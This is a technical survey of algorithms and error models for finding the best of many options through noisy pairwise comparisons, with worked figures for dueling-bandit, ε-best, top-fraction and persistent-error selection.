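The closest rivals each add the most to the sum. With ten proposals, the runner-up accounts for 41% of the sum, and the three closest rivals for about two thirds. With 100, the runner-up's share drops to 14%, and the nine closest rivals make up 36%. The bottom 50 proposals still contribute 30%, because no margin can exceed one half, so even the weakest rival adds at least 4 to the sum. On these figures, near ties don't dominate the sum in a large field.

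But actual fields vary around these expected positions. In about one in ten fields of 100 proposals, the top two are less than 0.04 apart. At a distance of 0.04, the best proposal beats the runner-up only 51.1% of the time, and the runner-up's term rises from 99 to about 7,850. If the other proposals stay where they were, the whole sum is roughly 8,900, 88% of it from the runner-up. In about one field in a hundred, the distance is below 0.004 and the runner-up's term is at least a hundred times larger than it is at 0.04. Each tenfold drop in distance makes such fields ten times rarer and the term a hundred times larger, so the average of the sum over all possible fields is infinite. A person can therefore plan for a typical field, but no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every field.

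Regret is less sensitive to options of nearly equal quality. Yue and Joachims simulated sets of up to 500 options with normally distributed quality and a similar rule for turning differences in quality into win probabilities. Average regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of options.

The judge's noise also matters. If it were half the spread of quality, the best of 100 would beat a runner-up 0.36 away about 69% of the time, and the runner-up's term would fall to about a quarter of its size. Small margins occur in practice. Of the six search rankers that Yue and Joachims tested, the best had margins of only 0.04 to 0.05 over three of the others.

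### Is the exact best worth finding?

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek object that separating near ties takes many questions and makes little difference. Ren and colleagues study approximate selection as well as exact selection, partly because extremely close pairs take so many comparisons to separate.

In the bell-curve example, the objection is mostly right. The runner-up out of 100 proposals is still 2.15 standard deviations above average, which is 86% of the best one's advantage. Picking one of the top two by coin flip loses, on average, half the distance d between them. If they are 0.36 standard deviations apart, about 150 answers (by the Hoeffding formula) would save up to 0.18 standard deviations, while at a distance of 0.04, about 11,800 answers would save up to 0.02. For small distances, the number of answers needed grows with 1/d² and the benefit shrinks with d, so the number of answers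 per unit of quality gained grows with 1/d³.

The objection is weaker when the margin is small because the judge can't see the difference. Suppose the noise is ten times the spread of quality, as it might be for a reader outside their own field. The best of 100 proposals then beats the runner-up 51% of the time and an average proposal only 57% of the time, even though its quality is 2.5 standard deviations above average. Someone who dismissed every margin below 0.08 as a near tie would accept the average proposal in its place. A small margin shows only that this judge has trouble seeing the difference. Deciding whether the difference matters takes other evidence, such as a better judge's opinion.

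Nobody knows beforehand which pairs are close. People find out by trying and failing to separate them, and by then they have spent much of the effort.

### What happens in a tie

If two options are exactly equal, a procedure with no tolerance usually never stops. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, note that no finite number of comparisons can decide which of two tied options is better. Suppose a procedure picks the better of two options, A and B, with failure probability at most δ, however small the margin. If B is slightly better, the procedure picks A with probability at most δ. Within any fixed number of comparisons, a tiny margin produces almost the same results as a tie, so in a tie the procedure also picks A with probability at most δ. By the same argument with A slightly better, it picks B in a tie with probability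 at most δ. In a tie it therefore stops with probability at most 2δ, so for δ = 0.05 it runs forever at least 90% of the time.

Ren and colleagues assume there are no exact ties, because "the best" isn't well defined when two options share first place. Letting the judge answer "equal" doesn't help in their model, because they treat that answer as a win for one of the two options, chosen at random.

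Ties between weaker options can also waste comparisons in some procedures. A knockout that runs every match until the result is certain can get stuck in the first round on two equally bad proposals, which seems quite possible if one AI system wrote both and they are near copies. Comparing every option with a strong one avoids this, because the two bad proposals never have to be compared with each other.

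The lead rule always stops, but only because it assumes a minimum margin. With a lead of eight, which suits a margin of 0.10, a tied pair takes 64 answers on average. The rule is then equally likely to pick either option, which does no harm because they are equally good. If the margin is 0.02, the person stops after about 62 answers and picks the better option only 65% of the time. Choosing the lead in advance therefore means choosing a tolerance ε, the margin below which a wrong choice is acceptable.

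## How much cheaper it is to accept an option near the top

A person can relax the goal by accepting any option that the best one would beat only narrowly. This limits the comparisons spent on near ties, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of options, k. They can instead accept any option that ranks in, say, the top 1%. The number of comparisons then no longer depends on k, but the best option may be much better than the one they accept.

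### A tolerance in win probability

The idea of ignoring small differences predates the algorithms that use it here. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) credits Bechhofer with introducing, in 1954, the "indifference zone", a parameter for the smallest difference worth detecting. Procedures that use it often assume that the best option leads by at least that much. Li, Fan and Hong make a similar assumption in *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) and concede that it is strong in practice. The ε-best goal doesn't need this assumption. It allows the true best to beat the chosen option with probability up to one half plus ε, and it still makes sense when the top three proposals are almost identical.

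Falahatgar and colleagues reach this goal with an algorithm they call Knockout. It is an ordinary knockout tournament with random pairings, in which each match uses a subroutine called Compare. Compare takes a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After r answers it calculates a half-width

ĉ = √(ln(4r²/δ)/(2r))

around the observed share of wins, and it stops once that share is further than ĉ − ε from one half. A rule without a tolerance would wait until the distance exceeded ĉ. Compare can stop sooner because only one mistake matters, which is eliminating an option that is better by ε or more. If neither option pulls away, Compare stops after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers and the option with more wins advances.

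Knockout divides its total tolerance ε and failure probability δ among the tournament's rounds. In round i, it runs Compare with a tolerance of cε/2^(i/3), where c = 2^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.26, and a failure probability of δ/2ⁱ. If the best option remaining at the start of a round is better than its opponent by at least the round's tolerance, it almost certainly advances. If the gap is smaller, either may advance, but the winner is within the tolerance of the best option. Errors in the round's other matches don't add to the loss, so the round's failure probability has to cover only this one match.

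The total loss is then at most the sum of the losses from each round, under an assumption called the stochastic triangle inequality. For three options in order, it requires the margin between the first and third to be at most the margin between the first and second plus the margin between the second and third. If A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time, A can beat C at most 52% of the time. Without this assumption, small losses in several rounds could leave a large total loss. The constant c is chosen so that the tolerances of infinitely many rounds add up to exactly ε, and the rounds' shares of the failure probability, δ/2 + δ/4 + …, add up to δ.

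The cube root in 2^(i/3) comes from a trade-off between the number of comparisons and the total tolerance. A match needs about one over its squared tolerance in comparisons, and each round has half as many matches as the one before. If the tolerance also halved each round, each match would need four times as many comparisons, so each round would need twice as many as the last. If the tolerance stayed constant, the tolerances would add up to more than ε once there were enough options. For a fixed total tolerance, the number of comparisons is lowest when each round's tolerance is proportional to the cube root of its number of matches (ignoring logarithms), which means shrinking the tolerance by about 21% per round.

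### The count and its constants

Knockout needs on the order of k log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons, and no method can improve on this growth rate. If every better option beats every worse one slightly more than 55% of the time and ε is 0.05, only the true best is ε-best, so finding an ε-best option is as hard as finding the exact best when all margins are equal. Ren and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order for tolerances ε below 1/128 and failure probabilities δ below about 0.5%.

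The formula k ln(1/δ)/ε², taken literally, gives about 19,200 comparisons for 16 proposals with ε = δ = 0.05. Knockout's actual limits are much higher:

| Round | Matches | Tolerance | Failure share | Most answers per match | Most answers in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0103 | 2.5% | 20,600 | 164,700 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0082 | 1.25% | 37,900 | 151,400 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0065 | 0.63% | 68,300 | 136,600 |
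| 4 | 1 | 0.0052 | 0.31% | 121,500 | 121,500 |

The total is about 574,000 comparisons, 30 times what the formula gives when taken literally. For 1,024 proposals it is 66 million, 54 times the formula's result. The totals are higher mainly because each round gets only a small part of the tolerance, and the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that part.

Some of this is easy to avoid. The four tolerances in the table add up to only 0.03 because Knockout reserves the rest of the 0.05 for later rounds, which a field of 16 doesn't need. Scaling them up to a sum of 0.05 lowers the total to about 209,000. That is still far above Zhu and colleagues' proven minimum of about 1,200 for the equal-margin field just described.

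These figures are also maximums rather than averages. If one proposal beats another 75% of the time, Compare would typically settle their first-round match after about 107 answers, not 20,600. At 60%, it would take about 750. Only nearly tied pairs reach the maximum, but a random first round can easily contain one or two.

The earlier method from Yue and Joachims was more expensive. It compares each option with randomly chosen survivors, removes the option with the lowest share of wins once that share is clearly below the highest, and stops early when every survivor has enough comparisons on record. The count is of order k log(k/(εδ))/ε², so Knockout removes a factor of log k. With their published constants and the same settings, "enough" means about 347,000 comparisons for each survivor, or 5.5 million if all 16 are still in. (Part of the difference pays for generality, since their constants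 are meant to cover preferences that are only roughly transitive as well.)

In one simulation by Falahatgar and colleagues, the best of 15 options beat each of the others 60% of the time, while the margins among the other 14 shrank from 0.01 to 0.001. As those margins shrank, a rival procedure that finds the exact best by successive elimination needed many more comparisons, while Knockout needed the same number. In another test, which used a model that violates the triangle inequality, Knockout returned the best of ten options in every run except at the noisiest setting, where it returned the second best in 10 of 100 runs. Those runs still met the goal, because the best option's margin over the second best was only 0.0025.

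### When the tolerance saves anything

Accepting any option within ε of the best reduces the number of comparisons needed only if some rival is that close. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) quotes a lower limit on the number of scores needed in a related problem, where a person scores options one at a time instead of comparing them. A rival more than ε below the best adds one over its squared gap to that limit, and a closer rival adds only 1/ε².

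The same cap can be applied to the field of 100 proposals with normally distributed quality. In the typical field, the sum of 1/Δ² was 716 and the runner-up's margin was 0.10. A tolerance of 0.05 doesn't reduce that sum, because only the true best qualifies. A tolerance of 0.15 would also accept the runner-up and reduce the sum by about 8%. But in the unlucky field, where the top two were 0.04 standard deviations apart, a tolerance of 0.05 caps the runner-up's term at 400 instead of 7,850, and the sum falls from 8,900 to about 1,450. The cap also makes the average sum over all possible fields finite. So the ε-best goal is mainly worth adopting to protect against near ties, and it probably won't make an ordinary search much shorter.

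### Landing in the top fraction

Suppose instead that any proposal in the top fraction q will do. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to hire 100 people from more than ten thousand applicants. Finding the best 100 may be too costly, but 100 from the top 5% may be good enough.

If a person draws n options at random, the chance that none of them is in the top fraction q is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Drawing ln(1/δ)/q options is therefore enough to include one with probability 1 − δ. For the top 1% and δ = 0.05, the exact number is 299. It is the same for ten thousand options as for ten million. (In a small set it is slightly lower, because the person doesn't draw the same option twice: 258 are enough when k is 1,000.)

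A judge who never errs could then find the best of the 299 sampled options with 298 comparisons, and it would be in the top 1% of all the options with probability 95%. Finding the best of 10,000 would take the same judge 9,999 comparisons. If the judge can err, the 5% failure probability has to cover both drawing a poor sample and choosing badly from it. Allowing 2.5% for each raises the sample to 368. If each comparison is wrong with probability 0.25, the sharp formula gives about 2,500 comparisons to find the best of the sample, and adding a third to a half for real procedures makes that 3,300 to 3,700. For k = 1,024, this is less than half of the 8,400 needed to find the exact best. For k = 10,000, the formula gives about 55,000 comparisons for the exact best, while the number needed for the top-1% goal stays the same.

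Making this method more reliable requires both more options in the sample and more comparisons per option. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.25% doubles each, so the total number of comparisons quadruples. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Gong and Sellke, 2023) points out that an early paper on this goal, *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018), had the same problem.

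Gong and Sellke's own method avoids it. They assume an unlimited supply of options, which is a fair description of an AI system that can go on writing proposals, and each judgement in their model is a yes or no about one option. Their target is an option within ε of the top fraction q. The method has two phases:

1. It draws of order log(1/δ)/q options and scores each one only a few times. Many individual scores will be off, but together they give a reliable estimate of the score that separates the top fraction from the rest.
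2. It draws new options one at a time, scores each one carefully, and accepts the first whose average comes close enough to that cutoff. On average this takes only of order 1/q new options.

The first phase scores many options a few times each, and the second scores a few options many times each. The total number of scores is of order log(1/q) log(1/δ)/(qε²), which matches the proven lower bound except for the log(1/q) factor. Someone who judges only pairs has no absolute score to use as a cutoff, but could compare new options against a strong one from the first batch. This seems a reasonable substitute, though Gong and Sellke's guarantee doesn't cover it.

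Knowing the cutoff in advance reduces the number of comparisons further. The 2018 paper by Ren, Liu and Shroff gives matching upper and lower limits, of order (1/q + log(1/δ))/ε², for finding a single option this way. For the top 1% and δ = 0.05, the part that depends on q and δ is 103, compared with 300 when the cutoff is unknown. Their procedure draws 110 options, which include a top-1% option at least two times in three, and makes a rough choice among them. It then checks that candidate carefully against the cutoff and starts again if the candidate fails. Because a bad sample can be detected and replaced, the sample doesn't have to be large enough to make a top-1% option nearly certain.

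If many options are near the best, the number of comparisons needed to find an ε-best option could also be independent of k, but only for a person who doesn't need proof of success. Certifying that a choice is within ε of the best requires looking at all k options, because any unread one might be far better. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* makes the corresponding point for scored options, where the number of scores needed to certify a choice grows with k however many good options there are.

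*Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) studies procedures that return a good option without having to certify that it is good. If m of the k options are good and the rest are clearly worse, this takes of order (k/m) log(1/δ)/ε² samples, so the size of the field matters only through the fraction of options that are good. If instead an option's distance from the best grows as a power of its rank divided by k, the number of samples doesn't depend on k, because the number of good options grows in proportion to the field. The paper fits a curve of this kind to the best 150 entries in a New Yorker cartoon caption contest, which suggests that such fields occur in practice.

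### The chance of the best or the expected loss

Under all the goals so far, a result is either a success or a failure. For example, the probability of correct selection is the chance of choosing the exact best option. The alternative is the expected opportunity cost, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best, on average. Bandit researchers call it simple regret.

In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) argue that correct selection suits specialized or high-stakes decisions in which anything but the best counts as a failure. They prefer expected loss for ordinary choices, where a serious mistake is far worse than a marginal one. The two measures agree when someone chooses among 16 repairs for a fault and only one works, because every wrong choice is equally bad. They differ when someone chooses among 16 project proposals and several would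 do well.

In the bracket of 16 where the person judges each match once with an error rate of 0.25, the best proposal fails to win 68% of the time. If quality follows a normal distribution, the winner is still 1.05 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 1.77 for the best proposal. The 15 comparisons therefore achieve 59% of what a perfect choice would gain over a random pick. The true figure is probably higher, since a real judge would make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large.

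The two measures can also rank procedures differently. Suppose one procedure finds the best of 100 proposals 80% of the time and otherwise returns an average one, while a second finds the best 60% of the time and otherwise returns one of the next four. With normally distributed quality, the expected loss is about 0.50 standard deviations for the first and 0.25 for the second. An ε-best guarantee doesn't fix this, because it doesn't limit the loss in the 5% of cases where the procedure fails.

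Zhao and colleagues point out that the expected loss equals the chance that the loss exceeds ε, added up over every value of ε. A procedure that does well at all tolerances, without the user having to choose one, therefore also has a low expected loss. They add that the chance of missing the exact best necessarily depends on the gap between the top two options, which makes it uninformative until the number of samples is very large. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in simulations with many options. With a budget proportional to k, the chance of selecting the best could fall to zero as more options crowded near the top, so they used the probability of selecting a good option instead.

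Expected loss seems the better measure in most cases for a person choosing one proposal to carry out, but it requires a scale of quality, and comparisons alone give only win probabilities.

### When the best is far ahead of the rest

A top-1% option can be much worse than the best one, and how much worse depends on the tail of the quality distribution. Gong and Sellke adopt the top-fraction goal because nearly best options may be arbitrarily rare, in which case no procedure is guaranteed to find one without further assumptions.

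The figures below compare a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one in which the chance that quality exceeds x is 1/x². All except the cutoff are medians, and the two columns use different units.

| | Normal | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for the top 1% | 2.33 | 10 |
| Best of 299 random options | 2.83 | 21 |
| Best of all 10,000 | 3.81 | 120 |

If quality is normally distributed, a person who reads 299 of the 10,000 proposals and picks the best of them gets about three quarters of the advantage of the best of all 10,000, but with the heavy tail they get about a sixth, even though they have met the top-1% goal. A smaller q helps, but the sample size grows with 1/q, and at q = 1/k the person is looking for the exact best again.

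Heavy tails do make the exact best easier to recognize. In this example, the best option is typically 41% better than the runner-up, however large k is. If the judge's noise is no greater for excellent proposals than for ordinary ones, a gap that large takes few comparisons to detect. Most of the effort then goes into screening every option once or twice, and a person who suspects a heavy tail should probably read every proposal briefly instead of studying a random sample carefully.

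If the best of the first few hundred proposals is far ahead of the second best, a heavy tail is more likely. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only the top few proposals.

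## Errors that repeating the question does not remove

The counts so far are based on the assumption that every repeat of a comparison gives new evidence. *A Nearly Optimal Algorithm for Approximate Minimum Selection with Unreliable Comparisons* (Leucci and Liu, 2018) makes the same assumption for errors such as those caused by cosmic rays disturbing a computer's circuits. It is reasonable there because the same ray does not disturb two comparisons. It is less reasonable for a human reader, who is more likely to be misled by the same thing when repeating a comparison.

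### Asking the same person twice

*Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler measured how much people gain by answering twice, using numerical estimates rather than comparisons. They asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger for a group that gave its second guesses three weeks later.

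Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people 50 to 100 asterisks and then asked them how many they had seen. Averaging each person's own estimates improved accuracy for untrained people. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate, but each person's answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped. If comparisons work the same way, asking an expert to judge the same pair several times mostly wastes the expert's time.

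A persistent error is a wrong answer that a person repeats every time they judge the same pair. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) defines a model in which all errors are persistent. Each pair has a single answer, which is wrong with probability p, independently of the answers for other pairs. One of the paper's examples is a soccer league, where nobody can replay the season to find out which team is better. Real people probably fall between this model and one in which repeated answers to the same pair have independent errors, and a long gap between sittings seems to make the errors more independent.

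Taking the majority of one person's repeated answers doesn't help if their errors are persistent, meaning they give the same wrong answer each time they are asked. In a bracket of 16 where each answer has a p = 0.25 chance of being wrong, using the majority of nine independent answers per match raises the best proposal's chance of winning from 32% to 82%. If the errors are persistent, all nine answers are the same, so the chance stays at 32%.

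### Why no budget brings failure below p

Let A be the best option and B the second-best, and suppose every pair has the same error rate p. A and B each beat any third option with probability 1 − p, so even if we know they are the top two, comparing them with other options doesn't help us decide which is better. Only the direct comparison between them helps, and repeating it always gives the same answer, which is wrong with probability p. A procedure that fails with probability less than p when A is best must fail with probability greater than p when B is best. No procedure can therefore guarantee a failure probability below p, however many comparisons it uses.

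The lowest possible error rate is higher than p, because the third- and fourth-best options can also appear to be the best. Suppose somebody reveals which four of 16 proposals are the top four, but not their order. Comparisons with the other 12 are then useless, which leaves the six pairs among the top four. With p = 0.25, checking all 64 possible sets of answers to those six pairs shows that the best possible rule finds the best proposal 57.4% of the time. A person who judged all 120 pairs without this information couldn't do better. With independent errors, a bracket found the best proposal 95% of the time after 117 comparisons on average.

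*Tolerant Algorithms* (Klein, Penninger and colleagues, 2011) gives a method that finds the maximum under persistent errors in time proportional to k, the number of options. Its failure probability goes to zero as p, the chance that a comparison is wrong, goes to zero. More comparisons can't bring the failure probability to zero, so the only way to improve the result is to find a more accurate judge.

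The argument for the floor at p assumes that all comparisons have the same error rate. If the best option beats weak rivals more reliably than the second-best does, their records against those rivals help tell the two apart. In the earlier example of 100 proposals with normally distributed quality and noise, the best proposal wins its direct comparison with the runner-up only 60% of the time. If the judge compares each of the two once with all 98 other proposals, the best one has the better record about 80% of the time.

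That 80% still depends on errors in different pairs being independent, which may be too optimistic for a human judge. If a confident tone makes a proposal look better than it is, it will probably do so against every opponent. In the extreme case, the judge misreads each proposal by its own fixed amount in every comparison. The answers are then consistent, k − 1 comparisons find the proposal that looks best, and further comparisons add no information. In the same field of 100, that proposal's true quality is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the true best.

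### A list that is nearly in order

If errors are persistent but independent between pairs, the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is still close to the true order. Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, this ranking puts every option within order log k places of its true position. The displacements sum to order k, so the average displacement doesn't grow with k.

A simplified version of their argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a ranking puts one option m places too high and everything else in the right order. This ranking contradicts no more answers than the true one only if at least half of the option's m comparisons with the options it has jumped over were wrong. With p = 0.25, the chance of that is 4.9% for nine places, 1.2% for 17 and about 0.1% for 33. Among 1,024 options, we would therefore expect very few to be more than about 33 places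 too high. (The full proof is harder, because many options can be out of place at the same time.)

No procedure can do better than order log k. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved this by exchanging two options. Take two options whose true ranks differ by d, and swap them along with all their answers. The procedure receives exactly the same answers as before, so it returns the same list, which is now wrong about these two if it was right before. The swap changes the probability of the answers only through comparisons among the two options and those ranked between them, 2d − 1 comparisons in all. It follows that any procedure puts the two in the wrong order with probability at least

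½ × (p/(1 − p))^(2d − 1).

With p = 0.25, the chance that two options come out reversed is 1 in 6 for neighbours, 1 in 54 for options two places apart and 1 in 486 for options three places apart. Each extra place divides the chance by only nine, so if the number of options, k, is large enough, some pair about log k places apart will probably come out reversed.

Geissmann and colleagues also gave a procedure, RiffleSort, that reaches the log k limit in time of order k log k. It starts with a small group and repeatedly inserts a batch of new options that doubles the size of the list. A search finds an approximate position for each new option, using on the order of log k comparisons. Inserting the batch pushes options further from their true places, so the procedure then repairs the list by comparing options with others nearby, in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. The proof requires p below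 1/4 if every pair has the same error rate, and below 1/11 if the person knows only an upper limit on the error rates. Whether any procedure can do this in the same time for every p below one half is an open problem.

A human judge's time goes into making the comparisons, and Braverman and Mossel had already reached order k log k comparisons for any p below one half. But the computation that follows the comparisons makes their method impractical. Geissmann and colleagues calculate from the original analysis that the running time is bounded by k to a power of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴. With p = 0.1, that power is about 270,000.

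### What this means for the top of the list

The option in first place on such a list is one of the best few, and the true best is among the first few places, where "few" means on the order of log k. Suppose that, out of 1,024 proposals, the one in first place is actually the tenth best. If quality follows a normal distribution, that proposal still has about 72% of the best proposal's advantage over the average. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, its quality is only about a quarter of the best proposal's.

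The proven constants are much too large to use for setting the length of a shortlist. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2017) gives explicit constants for an earlier procedure. With an error probability of p = 0.02 and k = 1,024 options, its formula allows an option to land several thousand places from its true position, which is more places than the list has. The procedure did far better in the paper's simulations, where displacements seemed to grow only with log k for any p below about 1/4.

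Someone who wants only a good option doesn't need the whole list. In *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021) draw a random sample of order log(k/δ) options and compare every other option with each one in the sample. They discard options with too few wins and repeat this on the order of log k times. With probability 1 − δ, the procedure returns an option whose rank is of order log²(k/δ), after order k log²(k/δ) comparisons. The rank and the number of comparisons are both slightly worse than the best known, but the procedure is simpler.

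Addanki and colleagues' method works because comparing a proposal with many different opponents can replace repeating the same question. If a proposal is better than 17 others and each answer is wrong with probability p = 0.25, it loses to most of them 1.2% of the time, the same error rate as a majority of 17 independent answers to one question. But these comparisons can separate two proposals only if enough of the opponents rank between them, so they can't separate the best from the second-best.

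### When only close pairs go wrong

In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), every option has a value, and a person comparing two options always picks the better one if their values differ by more than some threshold. If the values differ by less, the person may pick either option, including whichever does the most damage to the search for the best option. The model makes no assumption about how probable each answer is. The threshold comes from psychophysics, where the "just noticeable difference" is the smallest difference between two stimuli, such as two weights, that a person can reliably detect.

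Suppose the threshold is 5 points on a 100-point scale and the best proposal is worth 90. A person who judges every pair once and picks the proposal with the most wins will always get one worth at least 80, which is two thresholds below the best. A proposal worth 79, for example, can beat only proposals worth 84 or less. The best proposal beats all of those and the one worth 79 as well, so the proposal worth 79 can't have the most wins.

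No procedure can guarantee a loss of less than two thresholds. Acharya and colleagues give the example of three options worth 0, 1 and 2 thresholds. The model allows the person to prefer 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 to 0. Each option then has one win and one loss, so the answers don't distinguish between them. If the labels are in random order, any procedure picks the worst option at least a third of the time. With more options arranged similarly, the chance of picking an option two thresholds below the best approaches one half.

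Judging every pair is expensive, and the two papers give faster methods:

| Method | Furthest below the best | Comparisons, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, each match judged once | 10 thresholds | 1,023 |
| Every pair once (round-robin) | 2 thresholds | 523,776 |
| Ajtai and colleagues' elimination method | 2 thresholds | at most 65,536 |
| Acharya and colleagues' quick-select | 2 thresholds | under 2,048 on average |

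In a knockout among 1,024 options, the best remaining option can get worse by up to one threshold in each of the ten rounds. Ajtai and colleagues' method takes 32 of the options, compares all pairs among them, and then compares the one with the most wins against every remaining option. The options that lose to it are eliminated, and the process repeats until at most 32 remain, which are compared in a final round-robin. If the best option is eliminated, the option that beat it is at most one threshold worse. That option also eliminates everything more than two thresholds below the best, so all the options left are within two thresholds of the best. For 16 options the method saves no comparisons, because its limit of 128 is higher than the 120 in a round-robin.

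Quick-select compares a randomly chosen option with all the others, keeps those that beat it, and repeats. It needs few comparisons on average only if the answers are fixed before the search begins, as they are for a person with persistent errors, who would give the same answer whenever a pair came up. If the answers depend on what the person has just read, quick-select may need as many comparisons as a round-robin. For that case, Acharya and colleagues combined quick-select with a knockout. The combination finds an option within two thresholds of the best, with failure probability δ, using order k log(1/δ) comparisons.

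Which error model fits people's answers depends on what they are comparing. Addanki and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two pairs of items were closer together and took the majority answer of three workers. For one set of photographs, errors almost disappeared once one distance was more than 1.45 times the other, as the threshold model predicts. For a set of Amazon products, substantial errors remained at all distances, which fits a fixed error rate better. Proposals may well be more like the products, since a reader can miss a serious flaw in a proposal that is much worse than its rival.

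### When other judges help

Asking different people can give independent errors even if each person's own errors persist. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* found that, for numerical estimates, averaging one's answer with another person's was better than averaging it with one's own second answer. If the judges err for unrelated reasons, such as gaps in their own knowledge, and don't confer, the earlier counts of repeated answers can be read as counts of judges. In a bracket of 16 with p = 0.25, 17 answers per match were enough for a 95% chance of finding the best option, so 17 people who each judge all 15 matches once can reach that chance, even though one person repeating the same errors can't.

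One person could sort 1,024 proposals and pass the top ten to a panel of 17 others, who would make 153 comparisons in total. If the best proposal is on the shortlist, the panel would find it about 95% of the time.

New judges don't help with errors that come from the proposals themselves and mislead every reader. Suppose that in 10% of pairs every judge prefers the worse proposal, while in the other 90% each judge errs independently one time in six. A single judge is then wrong 25% of the time overall, just as before. The table shows how often the majority is wrong:

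| Answers per pair | One person with persistent errors | Judges with independent errors | Judges with partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 25% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| 17 | 25% | 1.2% | 10.1% |

With three judges, the last two columns are almost the same, so judges who share errors can look independent in a small panel. Adding more judges can't bring the error rate below 10%, because the shared errors remain. In a bracket of 16, the best proposal has to win four matches, so if the misleading pairs occur independently, even an unlimited panel would find it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

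Addanki and colleagues' crowd data don't show how common shared errors are. On the closest distances, the majority of three workers was right as little as 50% of the time. This could happen if the workers were all misled in the same half of the cases, or if they were guessing. Checking how often the workers agreed with each other would distinguish the two explanations, because guessers agree only by chance.

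Extra judges can also make the result worse. Suppose a polished but weak proposal is compared with a better one, and each judge independently picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of nine judges then picks the better one 27% of the time, and a majority of 17 only 20%. A larger panel of similar readers, or of AI judges that also favor polish, would make the wrong choice more likely. If the judges err because none of them can assess a budget, one accountant would be more useful than ten more readers.

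## What happens when preferences form no consistent order

A person who weighs several criteria can have preferences that form a cycle. Suppose they compare proposals on cost, speed and originality, and prefer whichever of two proposals is better on at least two of these. Proposal A is the cheapest, followed by B and C. B is the fastest, followed by C and A. C is the most original, followed by A and B. The person then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Repeating the comparisons doesn't remove the cycle, because none of the answers is a mistake. Bengs and colleagues point out that the meaning of "best" is much less obvious for comparisons than for numerical scores, partly because of such cycles.

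It is hard to guess how often this happens with proposals. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, modelled professional matches in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and estimated that more than 70% of triples of players break strong stochastic transitivity, though most of these triples may not be cycles. But Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, cite experiments on human choice in which strong transitivity usually held.

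### Three degrees of transitivity

Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three standard conditions on how A does against C:

- **Strong:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two percentages.
- **Moderate:** A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two. (The paper's own version is slightly stricter about ties.)
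- **Weak:** A beats C at least half the time.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Moderate and weak hold | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Only weak holds | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| None holds (a cycle) | 60% | 70% | 40% |

Weak transitivity is the least that must hold for a ranking to exist at all.

Any model that gives each option a single quality score, such as Thurstone's, satisfies strong transitivity, but strong transitivity also allows preferences that no single score can produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of a buyer who always picks the more economical of two cars if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. Four cars do 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort follows the same order. Car 1 beats car 2 75% of the time, and car 3 beats car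 4 62.5% of the time. If each car had a single score, car 1 would therefore lead car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4, and would win at least as often. But car 1 beats car 3 only 87.5% of the time, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it does 12 kilometres per litre more.

### Where the count stays proportional to k

The Knockout algorithm needs both strong transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, showed that strong transitivity alone is enough to find an ε-best option with order k log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons.

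Their basic procedure keeps a champion and compares each challenger with it 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε² times. The challenger takes over if its share of wins is at least 1/2 + ε/2. A challenger that is better by ε or more almost certainly takes over, and a worse one almost certainly doesn't, so the champion almost certainly never gets worse. If the challenger is better by less than ε, either result is acceptable. If the true best option fails to take over, the current champion must be within ε of it. By strong transitivity, any better champion that follows is also within ε.

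With ε = δ = 0.05, the champion method takes about 77,500 comparisons for 16 proposals and 8.7 million for 1,024, compared with Knockout's limits of 574,000 and 66 million. The champion method has an extra factor of log k, but its constants are so much smaller that the factor doesn't matter at any realistic size. The full method removes the factor by first filtering the options against a strong one from a random sample, much as Zhu and colleagues' procedure does.

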